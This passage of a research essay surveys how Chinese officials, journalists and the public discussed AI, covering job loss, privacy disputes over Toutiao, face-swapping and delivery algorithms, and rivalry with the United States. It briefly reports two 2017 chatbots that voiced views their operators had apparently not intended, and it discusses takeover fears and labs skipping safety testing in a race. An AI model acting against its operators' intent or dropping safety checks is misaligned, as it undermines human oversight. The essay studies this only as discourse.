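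Lee's New York Times column, "The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence", is the clearest attempt to shift attention from existential risk to job loss. According to Zhang Zhiying's summary, Lee thought the possibility of AI becoming conscious and controlling humans was worth discussing but not pressing, since it was centuries away if it ever came, and he saw retraining workers as the urgent task.

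The article about jobs might have persuaded some readers to stop worrying about an AI takeover and might have introduced others to the idea. It also covered a speech in which Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, warned that AI might lead to a third world war and would make people unhappy by eliminating jobs.

Ordinary people also discussed these subjects together. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found the public anxious about a future in which AI could threaten both their jobs and their humanity, and some respondents to the 2021 survey on strong AI named unemployment among its risks. In the Marxist post on Zhihu, the writer suggested that AI might run the economy directly after capitalism. The writer presented this as a good outcome, though another might have called it loss of control.

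In the Academy's surveys, anxiety about keeping up and worry about AI's harms both rose between 2019 and 2023, which weakly suggests that anxiety about work did not crowd out other fears. The evidence is weak because "harms" could mean fraud or unemployment as easily as extinction, and because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Experiments by Wu and colleagues also suggest this, since more alarming descriptions of job loss increased people's sense of threat from AI. They defined that threat broadly enough to include danger to human safety, but did not measure fear of extinction separately.

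Some writers linked losing work to losing a reason to live. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee (2018) reasoned that if AI can do repetitive tasks, those tasks cannot be what makes us human, and that people would have more time to ask why they exist. He suggested that they exist to create. IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* listed damage to people's "delicate souls" among the disruptions Lee hoped to avert, alongside damage to national economies and the global balance of power. These concerns are about humanity's future but not its survival. A researcher would have to decide whether to code such a text as employment, humanity or both.

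### The rise in job worries after 2023

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese AI regulation and company policy to rank seven AI risks over the coming decade. The impact on jobs rose from sixth to second, virtually tied with misinformation for first place. He calls the exercise very unscientific. A ranking also cannot show whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about others, because one risk can rise only if another falls.

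Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan, where the internet company Baidu was rolling out driverless taxis in 2024. That June, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of snatching drivers' rice bowls. A robotaxi then hit a pedestrian, and the argument became a top trending topic on social media. Semafor reports that drivers also paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing and cancelling rides. Sheehan heard the same story but could find no record of it online. He says it may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence.

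Young people were already struggling to find work after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, and many employees had their pay cut. In a September 2025 survey by Tencent's research institute, cited by ChinaTalk, nearly 80% of more than 3,000 internet users worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. According to ChinaTalk, young people seeking office careers are the most exposed, while an estimated 72% or so of Chinese workers have jobs requiring physical presence, which today's AI threatens less. Lee predicted roughly this order in 2017, with desk workers affected first and drivers and builders later.

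Official documents became blunter about job losses. China's 2024 AI safety framework referred vaguely to changing "traditional views on employment", while the 2025 version predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the State Council's General Office issued guidelines in October 2026 with 18 tasks, including early warning of employment risks and better social security for people in flexible work. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the guidelines also call for carefully managing how fast and how widely labour-intensive industries adopt AI.

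The courts have also intervened. A Hangzhou technology company told an employee that AI could do his quality checks and offered him a job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, it fired him. In April 2026 a court ruled for the employee, and the company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan. State media praised the ruling, but ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* (2026) notes that employers can avoid such protections by using short-term contracts, and that Zhihu users doubted the ruling would help workers much.

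Officials now worry about public anxiety over AI and jobs. In March 2026 the People's Daily published a commentary arguing that AI is not taking people's jobs. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily said that anxiety about technology, like AI, must be controllable, and told online platforms to stop promoting claims that people who don't use AI will be left behind.

### How strong the frame was before 2023

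In the 2018 survey, 82% of respondents saw AI as a present or future threat to their livelihoods, about the same as the share worried about their skills in 2025. The questions and samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but people evidently thought AI might take their jobs before ChatGPT or the Wuhan taxis appeared. This makes it hard to accept Semafor's description of the current anxiety as the first time in living memory that a new technology has met with apprehension in China instead of unrestrained enthusiasm.

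Job loss from AI seems to have become more prominent as an issue and politically riskier to ignore. Before 2023, many people agreed when asked that AI threatened jobs, but most were optimistic about the technology, and the threat was usually in the future. The 2017 plan mentioned employment, but it took a public row and a bad job market to make policy advisers treat AI unemployment as urgent.

In early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, policy advisers still ranked jobs sixth out of seven risks. If they were no more concerned about jobs in earlier years, fear of unemployment can hardly have kept human extinction off the official agenda. The fear was more widespread among the general public and could have had more effect there, but the surveys and posts mostly show worries about unemployment and extinction together.

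## Privacy and companies' use of algorithms

Fear of AI unemployment changed little in official policy before 2023, but complaints about news apps, face scans and delivery times had more effect. Several companies apologised or altered their products, and one magazine article led to a clause in a national regulation. These disputes are well known partly because they got results, so they do not show how often such complaints succeeded.

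### Toutiao and the missing editor, 2016–2018

ByteDance's Toutiao ("Headlines") was China's most popular news app by 2016. Its algorithm tracks what each reader clicks on and shows them more of the same.

In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao was a neutral platform. He said it should not try to instil values in its readers and did not need an editor-in-chief. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, recounts that the People's Daily soon replied, without naming Toutiao, that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

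The newspaper returned to the subject on 6 July 2017 with a commentary by Lu Hong, "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", which China Media Project (2017) translated. Lu conceded that algorithms save readers time and make journalists think about what audiences want, but complained that apps flooded people's screens with related stories they could not refuse. Lu argued that people click on horrific news out of instinct, and that "instinct is not intelligence". From 18 to 20 September, the newspaper's website published three more attacks, blaming recommendation algorithms for vulgar content, for trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and for copyright violations.

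Some of these complaints were justified. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that whenever user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. But Sheehan concludes that the party's main concern was who decided what news people saw. It had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let a program choose the stories. In *Arguing with Robots*, Laskai mentions a Chinese friend who liked Toutiao mainly because it filtered out "brainwashing media", meaning state media.

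In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with one that promoted the party's narratives. In April 2018 the regulator made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised publicly.

This complaint came from the authorities. Lu wrote like an irritated customer, but a researcher who counted the commentary as evidence of public worry about algorithms would be measuring the state's efforts to guide public opinion. The criticism was not part of a campaign against AI in general, since the State Council issued its 2017 AI plan the same month. Laskai contrasts Toutiao's treatment with that of companies working on face and voice recognition, which received government data and contracts because their products helped the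 state expand its control.

### Faces, 2018–2019

Megvii, a leading face-recognition company, belonged to that favoured industry but still came under attack. Mao and Shi-Kupfer report that in 2018 many people online criticised a Weibo video demonstrating Megvii's system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions in school. In 2019 the Ministry of Education issued guidance on mobile apps in education and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. Mao and Shi-Kupfer present this as a response to the backlash, but their account is very short, and guidance on educational apps in general may have had other causes. In their account, critics blamed the company rather than asking why any school would want such a system, and the ministry acted as the regulator.

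In March 2018 Robin Li, the co-founder of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) reports that a thread about the remark drew millions of views and thousands of critical replies. In one popular reply, a restaurant customer keeps ordering beef, is told each time that there is only caterpillar, and finally gives in. The writer concludes that Chinese people are more willing to eat caterpillars.

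Face-swapping became a public issue in February 2019, when an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The user apologised and removed the clip within two days. In April a legislative subcommittee announced an amendment to the civil code that banned using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness in violation of their rights.

The app Zao, which let people put their own faces into famous film scenes, followed in August. It became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Then users read the terms, which gave the company "irrevocable" and "perpetual" rights to everything they uploaded. They drove its rating down to two stars out of five, and several lawyers called for a boycott. Zao apologised and removed the provision. Two months later the internet regulator issued rules that banned the use of deep learning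 to spread fake news and required labels on fabricated video and audio. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry.

The same year, a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a safari park that required visitors to scan their faces. The court awarded Guo compensation and ordered the park to delete the facial data, but rejected his other demands. The case received a lot of coverage in China.

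Another law professor, Lao Dongyan, objected to a plan to use face recognition in Beijing's subway. Lao was less worried about companies than about the risk that "my information is being abused by public authorities". Lao had more success locally, where a neighbourhood committee agreed to make face scans optional after receiving a letter of protest.

### Delivery riders, 2020

In September 2020 the magazine Renwu ("People") published a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". About 6 million people delivered food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had almost 98% of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, planned routes and set deadlines, and kept shortening the deadlines as the companies competed. The recommended routes sometimes went against the traffic or through walls, and riders who were late paid fines, so they sped and ran red lights.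 One rider, Wei Lai, watched a bus kill a colleague at a junction and did not stop, because his own order was late.

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that the article had over 3 million views on Weibo within a month. Meituan and Ele.me both responded the day after publication. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of leeway, and Ele.me offered customers a button to wait five minutes longer, which critics said shifted the burden to customers. State media joined the criticism, and a leading television anchor told the platforms to treat their workers as people rather than machines.

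In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" and adopt a moderate one. A month later the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. They mostly covered online content, but one article required platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu investigation and the public anger had prompted that article. Of the cases covered here, this one has the most direct evidence that public anger changed a rule.

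The magazine's timing was also lucky. Sheehan and Du suggest the story might have seemed too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the government was championing its technology companies. By late 2020 the government was turning against them. Riders had much less freedom than journalists, and police detained those who tried to organise strikes. Meituan has since said that it shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times, but Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling and insecure.

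### The laws of 2021 and 2022

The Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021 came after most of these disputes. Jia argues that China's privacy laws are best understood as a response to public anger about the abuse of data. In Jia's account, the central leadership gains legitimacy and softens criticism of its own surveillance by protecting people from criminals, companies and local officials. The usual explanations, which Jia finds incomplete, are that the laws are meant to build trust in the digital economy, gain influence abroad and protect national security.

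AI gave people new reasons to want a privacy law, but many had wanted one before Zao and the safari park. Work on draft legislation began in the early 2000s, long before Zao, and much of the anger was about ordinary crime. In 2016 an 18-year-old, Xu Yuyu, died of a heart attack after a scammer used her personal details to steal her university tuition money, and the head of the university publicly called for a personal information law.

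The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. The official Chinese text cites the privacy law as one of its legal bases. The rules gave users the right to switch off recommendations, delete the tags apps use to profile them, and demand an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their rights. They also banned unreasonable price discrimination.

Other provisions grew out of the dispute over Toutiao. Companies must spread "positive energy" and have people intervene in lists of trending topics. This largely restores the role of editor-in-chief, which Zhang Yiming had said the app did not need. The regulation combines protection for users and workers with tighter political control of the news. The headline of CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translation of a Chinese article, calls the rules a world first, but the article also discusses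 the difficulty of putting them into practice.

Sheehan concludes that the AI regulations give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. Mao and Shi-Kupfer likewise note that the privacy law and the crackdown on technology companies do not constrain the government's own use of AI. Jia writes that the laws contain large exceptions for state surveillance, but that a national legislative office declared it unlawful for local regulations to let traffic police search drivers' phones.

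### What investigative journalists covered

Ji, Kuai and Zamith (2024), in *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, studied 23 investigations of AI and algorithms published on WeChat between January 2019 and May 2023. Their Sogou search for the Chinese terms for "algorithm" and "AI" returned over 45,000 results. They chose 11 investigations from the first 30 pages and found 12 more through the accounts that had published those 11. They read all 23 repeatedly, noting how each described the technology, the companies, the government and the consequences.

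This method can show the ways prominent journalists criticised AI, but not how common such criticism was. The sample has the usual limits of a search-engine sample, and the researchers looked only for investigations, which usually report problems. Fourteen of the 23 articles date from before 2023. Of the nine from 2023, five have ChatGPT in the title.

In a summary published by Sixth Tone, members of the research team identified three main criticisms. The first was that mechanical logic was invading human activities such as dating, where apps trained people to click on the "right" profiles instead of following their feelings. The second was that companies were turning everyday life into data for systems that even their engineers barely understood. The third was that people were losing control of their own time, as described in the Renwu investigation and in "My Boss Isn't Human", an article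 about automated surveillance and decision-making in factories and offices.

Most of the reporters relied on interviews, experts and public documents. The Renwu journalist began by approaching riders resting at the roadside, but some suspected her of working for the platforms, and most of the engineers she contacted refused to talk, citing confidentiality. Only one investigation clearly tried to test an algorithm. Its reporter requested rides from the same place at the same time on different phones, and in 5 of 12 tests the app Didi quoted a higher price on an iPhone, often by no more than half a yuan. This result proves little without a count of how often the other phone was quoted a higher price.

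The 23 articles contain almost nothing about the government's own use of AI. Ji and colleagues found that journalists acted as watchdogs over private companies but presented the state as the public's protector. One 2022 article described addictive algorithms and then praised the new rules as a pioneering move that let users "say goodbye to the fear" of excessive influence. It did not examine how officials had written the rules or what harm the rules might do.

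Ji and colleagues mention two possible reasons for this. Some journalists may sincerely believe they should support national development and social stability, and many must avoid criticising the state to keep their jobs and freedom. The articles alone cannot show which motive mattered more. The researchers also suggest that exposing a private company's failings can be an indirect way of criticising the state that let it grow.

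### A company to blame and a regulator to act

The disputes over Zao and the delivery riders developed in a similar way. People could point to a company that had done something wrong, the company could quickly fix part of the problem, and a regulator could take credit for fixing the rest. Journalists and commentators could therefore discuss the disputes at length without suggesting that the political system was at fault, and could help officials who already wanted to restrain the technology companies. Sixth Tone notes that investigations are more likely to bring concrete changes when they fit regulators' wider plans.

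State surveillance was harder to criticize, but some people did. The clearest example is the objection by Lao Dongyan, a professor at one of China's leading universities, to face recognition in a city's subway. During the pandemic, a commentator asked on the website of the party newspaper Guangming Daily how anyone could collect citizens' information "at will" in the name of disease prevention. In 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave 1,317 people red health codes, which restricted their movements, to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. The officials were later punished.

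According to Jia, the official account of privacy violations can blame greedy companies, criminals and careless local governments, but "never the central party-state itself". A large number of articles can therefore discuss privacy while saying almost nothing about the country's most powerful collector of personal data.

Censorship is one possible reason for the focus on companies. Another is that Chinese people may have disliked what companies were doing. In a 2019 survey of internet users in several countries, only 17% of Chinese respondents accepted private companies' use of face recognition, compared with 20% in Britain and 30% in the United States. But this dislike does not explain why investigative journalists almost never looked at the police or other public bodies.

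### Whether extinction fitted the pattern

None of the 23 investigations has a title about extinction or machines escaping human control, partly because Chinese journalists had very little to investigate on extinction risk before 2023. The Renwu reporter could interview injured riders and question Meituan, but nobody had yet suffered from superhuman AI, no Chinese company was known to be close to building it, and regulators had no product to withdraw or clause to delete.

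It does not explain why people would avoid the subject in essays, speeches and online posts. Extinction could even have been a safer topic than privacy because there was no Chinese culprit. The systems that made people think about superhuman AI, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, were largely foreign, and Chinese scholars criticised Google and Facebook more readily than companies at home. A warning that an American laboratory might build something uncontrollable would not have offended any Chinese company or ministry, though it would have been more awkward if the writer had also asked China to slow down.

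The investigations did contain a milder idea of losing control. Ji and colleagues found algorithms described as "taking control" of work and even "ruling" parts of life. But Meituan still controlled its algorithm, since it could give riders eight more minutes the day after a magazine complained. The riders had lost control of their working day to their employer's software, a problem that labour law can address.

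In August 2017 censors removed two chatbots that had learned from conversations with users to criticise the Communist Party. Laskai recounts that when someone asked one of them whether it loved the party, it asked in reply whether such corrupt and incapable politics could last. This was a small, real case of an AI system behaving in a way its operators had presumably not intended. The authorities treated it as forbidden speech, which removed a possible example of unreliable AI from view.

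It is harder to say whether arguments about privacy displaced fears of a machine takeover. The timing fits, because those fears faded on Zhihu after 2017, around the time that disputes about the use of faces and personal data became common. But privacy was a very minor concern in the Zhihu posts that Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected, so it seems unlikely to have displaced anything, although their search could easily have missed the huge Zhihu thread about Robin Li's remark. Comparing what the same users wrote before and after 2018 would be a better test.

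## Competition with the United States

People who worried about the United States complained that China had too little AI, while workers and app users complained that companies were using too much of it or using it badly. Those worried about the United States could still take AI's dangers seriously, but slowing down would also look risky to them.

### AlphaGo as a national challenge

Chinese technology leaders were asking for a national AI effort a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In March 2015 Baidu's Robin Li, a member of a national body that advises the government, proposed a state project called "China Brain", as Meng Jing (2015) reported in *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology*. On the news site Huanqiu, Zhou (2015) described what appears to be the same proposal in more detail. The plan included a shared platform with several hundred thousand servers, and research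 on medical diagnosis, self-driving, drones and military robots. Chinese research teams would compete with one another for support, instead of the state picking a winner in advance.

AlphaGo won its first game on 9 March 2016, during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body, so reporters could ask many scientists and executives about it. The next day the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily printed the reactions of eight of them.

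Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said the academy was launching a plan called AI 2.0 to seize the "technological high ground" of the era. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech recognition company iFlytek, said AI was ground that had to be fought for in the next industrial revolution. Xin Yingmei, a software executive, expected Chinese developers to try to catch up through AI applications.

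Three others discussed whether AI could threaten people. Wang Yongtian, a professor and Go enthusiast who had expected Lee Sedol to win, found Lee's loss a little frightening and mentioned Stephen Hawking's warnings. The physicist Pan Jianwei said there would be no singularity, because intelligence has limits. Wu Yirong, an academician, thought it was far too early to talk about AI controlling humans.

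None of the eight named the United States as the rival. A complaint about American success did appear in another article in the same issue, on gravitational waves, which American scientists had just detected. The physicist Zhang Xinmin said many people had asked why it was America again, and he regretted that China, the world's second-largest economy, had so little scientific influence. People in China were evidently used to seeing foreign breakthroughs as Chinese failures, whether or not they involved AI.

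Others soon read AlphaGo the same way. Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the Fudan Development Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Witnesses a Bright Prospect* that China trailed the United States but could catch up if the government made AI a priority, universities supplied talent and companies invested patiently. Zhang credited Stanford and MIT with the talent and theory behind AlphaGo, although DeepMind was a British company that Google had bought.

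Sun (2016), a Baidu engineer, disagreed with observers who thought Google was far ahead. *Time to put AI knowledge to use* argued that Chinese researchers published almost as many papers as Americans and that scientists everywhere were "cooperating rather than competing". Sun did see a gap in products. Baidu's system could beat humans at recognising a face in the laboratory but struggled to pick one out of a group of similar faces, and Chinese work on driverless cars was years behind Google's. Though fairly relaxed about the gap, Sun still argued for turning research into products sooner.

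Some people saw the challenge as one to humanity rather than to China. In a Chinese science journal in 2016, the neuroscientist Yang Xiongli asked how humanity could limit the harmful tendencies of machine intelligence. Fortune (2016) reported that a team of Chinese Go programmers planned to challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year.

Lee gave the best-known version of the story later, in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957 and started the space race. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the match against Lee Sedol, that an AI fever began "overnight", and that the government issued its 2017 plan less than two months after AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie.

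Some evidence links the Go matches to the plan. Two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the defeats played a role, according to Quartz. But an article reposted as Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* describes a second trigger, three reports on AI that the Obama administration published later in 2016. It also quotes the defence analyst Elsa Kania as saying that success at Go suggested AI could help commanders make decisions in war. Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) had connected the matches with the Chinese military's plans for "intelligentized" warfare.

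"Overnight" is an exaggeration. Li had made his proposal a year earlier, and the AI 2.0 plan was already in preparation when AlphaGo won its first game. Lee was an investor in Chinese technology companies, writing in English for an American publisher, and a sudden awakening made a better story than several years of lobbying. South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* notes that the Sputnik comparison was also applied in reverse, with China's 2017 plan becoming known as a Sputnik moment for Washington.

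### The trade and chip disputes

The consequences of being behind became more concrete in April 2018, when the United States banned American companies from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE. ZTE had to stop most of its operations until Washington lifted the ban that July. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, and in October it extended the restrictions to several AI companies, including iFlytek and Megvii, over their alleged part in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI and of the equipment for making them.

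After AlphaGo, falling behind meant that a foreign company had the better program. The ZTE case added the concern that a foreign government could bring a Chinese company to a halt. This concern was about control over supplies rather than control over machines. In 2018 Science and Technology Daily ran a series on 35 technologies that left China open to being "grabbed by the neck", which became a standard phrase for dependence on foreign suppliers.

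*The AI revolution and techno-nationalism* (2024), by a lecturer at Henan University, describes technological independence and competition as central topics on Chinese social media in the context of the trade war and the restrictions. That description is background rather than a finding, since the study analysed reactions to ChatGPT, and the study provides little evidence of how people discussed AI in 2018 or 2019. The reactions ranged from admiration of the West to anti-Western nationalism. People in China could not use ChatGPT, which deepened disagreements about the country's internet policy. Rivalry with the United States could therefore give people a reason to criticise Chinese restrictions as well as American ones.

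### Falling behind and racing

People who fear losing an AI race and people who fear the race itself reach different conclusions about safety. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is four months behind an American one, and proper safety testing takes six months. The Chinese laboratory would fall ten months behind if it did the testing alone, but would stay four months behind if both did it.

Someone afraid of falling behind will therefore oppose testing by China alone but has no reason to oppose testing by both countries. Someone who thinks the race itself is dangerous will worry that each laboratory will skip the tests because it doesn't know what the other is doing. That worry is a reason to have an agreement and some way of checking that both sides keep it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines from around the world, makes this argument, warning that a race makes technical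 precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

Fear of falling behind is much easier to find in Chinese texts from before 2023. On state television in 2018, one Chinese researcher presented caution as a disadvantage for the United States, saying that interest groups might make the country more cautious about new technologies, while China was "much less constrained" and cared about whether a technology could boost development.

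Some Chinese authors did warn about racing. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 called for global cooperation on governance, partly to "avoid malicious AI race". Some of the journal articles that Zhu reviewed treated arms races as a security problem or recommended international cooperation. The South China Morning Post article argued more directly that the winner of the AI race might unleash a power it could not control, but it appeared in English in Hong Kong. The mainland examples are brief, and they show that the argument was known but not that many people used it.

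One could also accept the competition without fearing defeat or recklessness. A Chinese academic on the same state channel said that no country could ever monopolise AI development. That view makes losing less frightening, but does not give anyone a reason to slow down.

The goal of the race also matters. In 2016 the "high ground" meant industries and applications. A race to build superintelligence raises the question of whether the winner can control what it has built, which a race to sell a good speech recognition system does not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that China still does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that almost only people in the West promote the stronger versions of the race story, and that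 many of them profit from it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that policy discussions inside the Chinese government are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and changes to the rules.

### AI on China's international television channel

*On the use of pride, hope and fear* (van Noort, 2022) examined how China's international state broadcaster, China Global Television Network (CGTN), used emotion in its videos about AI. On 11 March 2021, van Noort searched for "Artificial Intelligence" on CGTN's English-language YouTube channel, using a public computer and a new email account, and took the first 50 results. The videos, posted between 2016 and March 2021, ranged from short clips to long talk shows. For each one, she noted which emotions the words and images conveyed and what purpose those emotions served. The pattern was clear after 30 videos,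 and the other 20 confirmed it.

Hopeful commentators described China as catching up. One presenter said that China was "eager to join the race" to become the leading AI power, then asked whether it could win.

The videos showed pride in achievements including smart rubbish bins, bullet trains and wastewater treatment. One video reported that 32% of Chinese businesses used AI, compared with 22% in the United States and 18% in the European Union. The videos differed on whether China was behind the United States, level with it or ahead.

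Some of the fear CGTN described was American. In the title of one video, it asked why the United States was anxious about China's rise in AI, and the host asked a guest whether the country was losing confidence in itself. The host also asked whether people were exaggerating the "China threat".

When the videos discussed the dangers of AI itself, they mostly covered job loss and data privacy. They expressed both optimism and pessimism about jobs. They acknowledged privacy concerns but stressed that face recognition could find missing people and catch criminals.

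More extreme dangers came up only briefly. One programme cited Hawking's prediction that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. In another, an entrepreneur mentioned people who believe that AI "will get out of control", but within two sentences had moved on to say that new technologies had always made people fear for their jobs.

This is close to the pattern that commentators describe, with national rivalry, jobs and privacy all prominent and extinction barely mentioned. But it is weak evidence about discussion inside China, because the videos are in English, China blocks YouTube, and CGTN's job is to influence foreigners. The sample also depended on YouTube's search ranking, and van Noort does not count how many videos mentioned each risk. The study shows which worries a state broadcaster was willing to air abroad, including Hawking's warning.

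### From officials and companies to ordinary commenters

Almost everyone quoted so far on falling behind was an official adviser, an executive, an investor or a professor, so the idea of AI as a race may have belonged to people with a stake in AI policy and funding. For *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) studied policy documents and news reports and did fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng argues that international capital and the Chinese state, which puts development first, had come to talk about AI in similar terms. Both could use the threat of falling behind to justify more investment.

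Newspapers usually ask for the opinions of executives and professors, who would therefore be quoted most often even if everyone else agreed with them. Ordinary people apparently asked why it was America again, though a physicist reported the question.

*What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024), which Tsinghua University lists among its publications, analysed 114,393 comments about AI from Chinese social platforms, 40,618 from before the release of ChatGPT and 73,775 from after it. The study used a topic model and hand coding to examine commenters' views on what AI is, strategy for it and its use. It found that ChatGPT increased both enthusiasm and fear, and drew attention to national competition.

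This fits with ordinary commenters having been late to describe AI as a race with the United States, but the study's summary does not give the size of the change. The later sample is 82% larger than the earlier one, so comments about competition would have increased by 82% even if their share had stayed the same. "Drew attention to" suggests that the share rose too, though it doesn't mean the subject was absent before.

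The United States introduced new chip controls less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the comments posted under the controls would fall into the later group. Some of the new interest in competition may have been a response to the controls rather than to ChatGPT. Comparing comments from October and November 2022 with those from the months before and after could help separate the two effects.

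Experts were also anxious. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Jinghan Zeng, 2025) describes Chinese fears of losing ground to the United States and of threats to the regime's ideology. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, ties leadership in AI to the distribution of world power. These writers specialize in politics and security, so their work doesn't show how widely the public saw AI in these terms.

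Ren, Zhang and Yan (2024) compared what users of Weibo and X, formerly Twitter, expected of large AI models, and their findings suggest that rivalry did not dominate the discussion. Weibo users were more interested in practical applications and in what the models would do for the internet industry, and they expected AI to act as a creative worker more than in any other human role. Interest in China's internet industry can include a wish to beat American companies, but it can also be purely commercial.

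### Race talk in American media

American news coverage also often framed AI as a competition. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) looked for four frames in 125,567 English-language articles that mentioned AI, published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020. It identified a frame when certain words, such as "rivalry" or "arms race", appeared close to a mention of AI.

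| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was the most common frame, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as jobs, privacy and existential risk combined. American writers were already describing AI as a contest in 2015, when the frame's share of AI articles peaked. That was before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and two years before China's national AI plan.

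Much of this coverage was about business. The competition frame included rivalry between companies, and Google was the organisation these articles mentioned most. The sample also contains a lot of advertising. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43% of the AI articles and 30% of the uses of the competition frame, while The New York Times supplied 6% of those uses. A count of "race with China" in newspapers alone could give a very different result.

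The search found any of the four frames in only 2.6% of the AI articles, but the true share is probably higher. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles and found six in which the search had missed a frame. If those 250 were a fair sample of the articles in which the search found no frame, it missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Even so, the great majority of American articles about AI used none of the four frames, such as AI as a race or a threat to jobs.

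No one has run the same search on Chinese newspapers, so the study cannot show which country talked more about an AI race. It also has no separate category for extinction, and includes the phrases "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" in the killer robots frame, along with terms about the laws of war.

Fear of falling behind led American politicians to the same conclusion as some Chinese speakers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that members of both main parties argued that regulation must not stop the United States from outcompeting China. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines* recall that President Biden's senior officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job loss, but every private conversation came back to China.

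Americans also sometimes read more of a race into Chinese texts than was there. In 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave the standing committee of China's legislature a lecture called "The Innovative Development and Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence". The American translation was titled *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

Legislatures elsewhere reacted to ChatGPT differently from the Chinese commenters. *When Politicians Talk AI* compared debates in the United States, Singapore, the European Union and Switzerland, and found that the surge in debate after ChatGPT was mainly about ethics and regulation, although Americans also stressed defence. Legislators are supposed to talk about regulation, so this is not a fair comparison with social media, but it suggests that an interest in rivalry was not the only possible response.

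### Whether rivalry displaced fears of powerful AI

There is little sign that interest in national competition displaced fears about powerful AI. In March 2016, one newspaper article contained both calls to catch up and arguments about the singularity. After ChatGPT, commenters became both more fearful of AI and more interested in national competition. Those fears may have been about jobs or fraud, but a general rise in fear would be unexpected if competition were reducing concern about risk.

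Rivalry might instead have encouraged people to raise the danger and then dismiss it. China Daily's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016) mentioned the fear that AI could control or even enslave humans, called it unnecessary for the time being and looked forward to a global wave of AI research. At Fudan, Zhang Wenqiang joked that the easiest way to stop a robot from misbehaving was to unplug it, and compared giving up research because of potential risks to throwing the baby out with the bathwater. China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019) reported that Robin Li had proposed that the government organise research on AI ethics, but had said AI would never surpass and dominate humans.

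Li and Zhang wanted China to develop AI faster, so they had a motive for playing down its dangers. But the reasons they and China Daily gave were technical: machines could not match human creativity, AlphaGo was good only at tasks with fixed rules, and nobody understood the brain well enough to copy it. They did not argue that China had to catch up with the United States before it could worry about these dangers.

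## What was said about extinction and loss of control

Chinese newspapers carried warnings about AI ruling humanity well before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In June 2014, five months before the earliest posts in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's searches, Science and Technology Daily (2014) reported that the British physicist Stephen Hawking expected robots to become smarter than people and thought AI might be a real danger in the not too distant future. Over the next eight years, Chinese scholars argued in public about whether such machines were possible and whether anyone should build them.

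### Warnings from abroad

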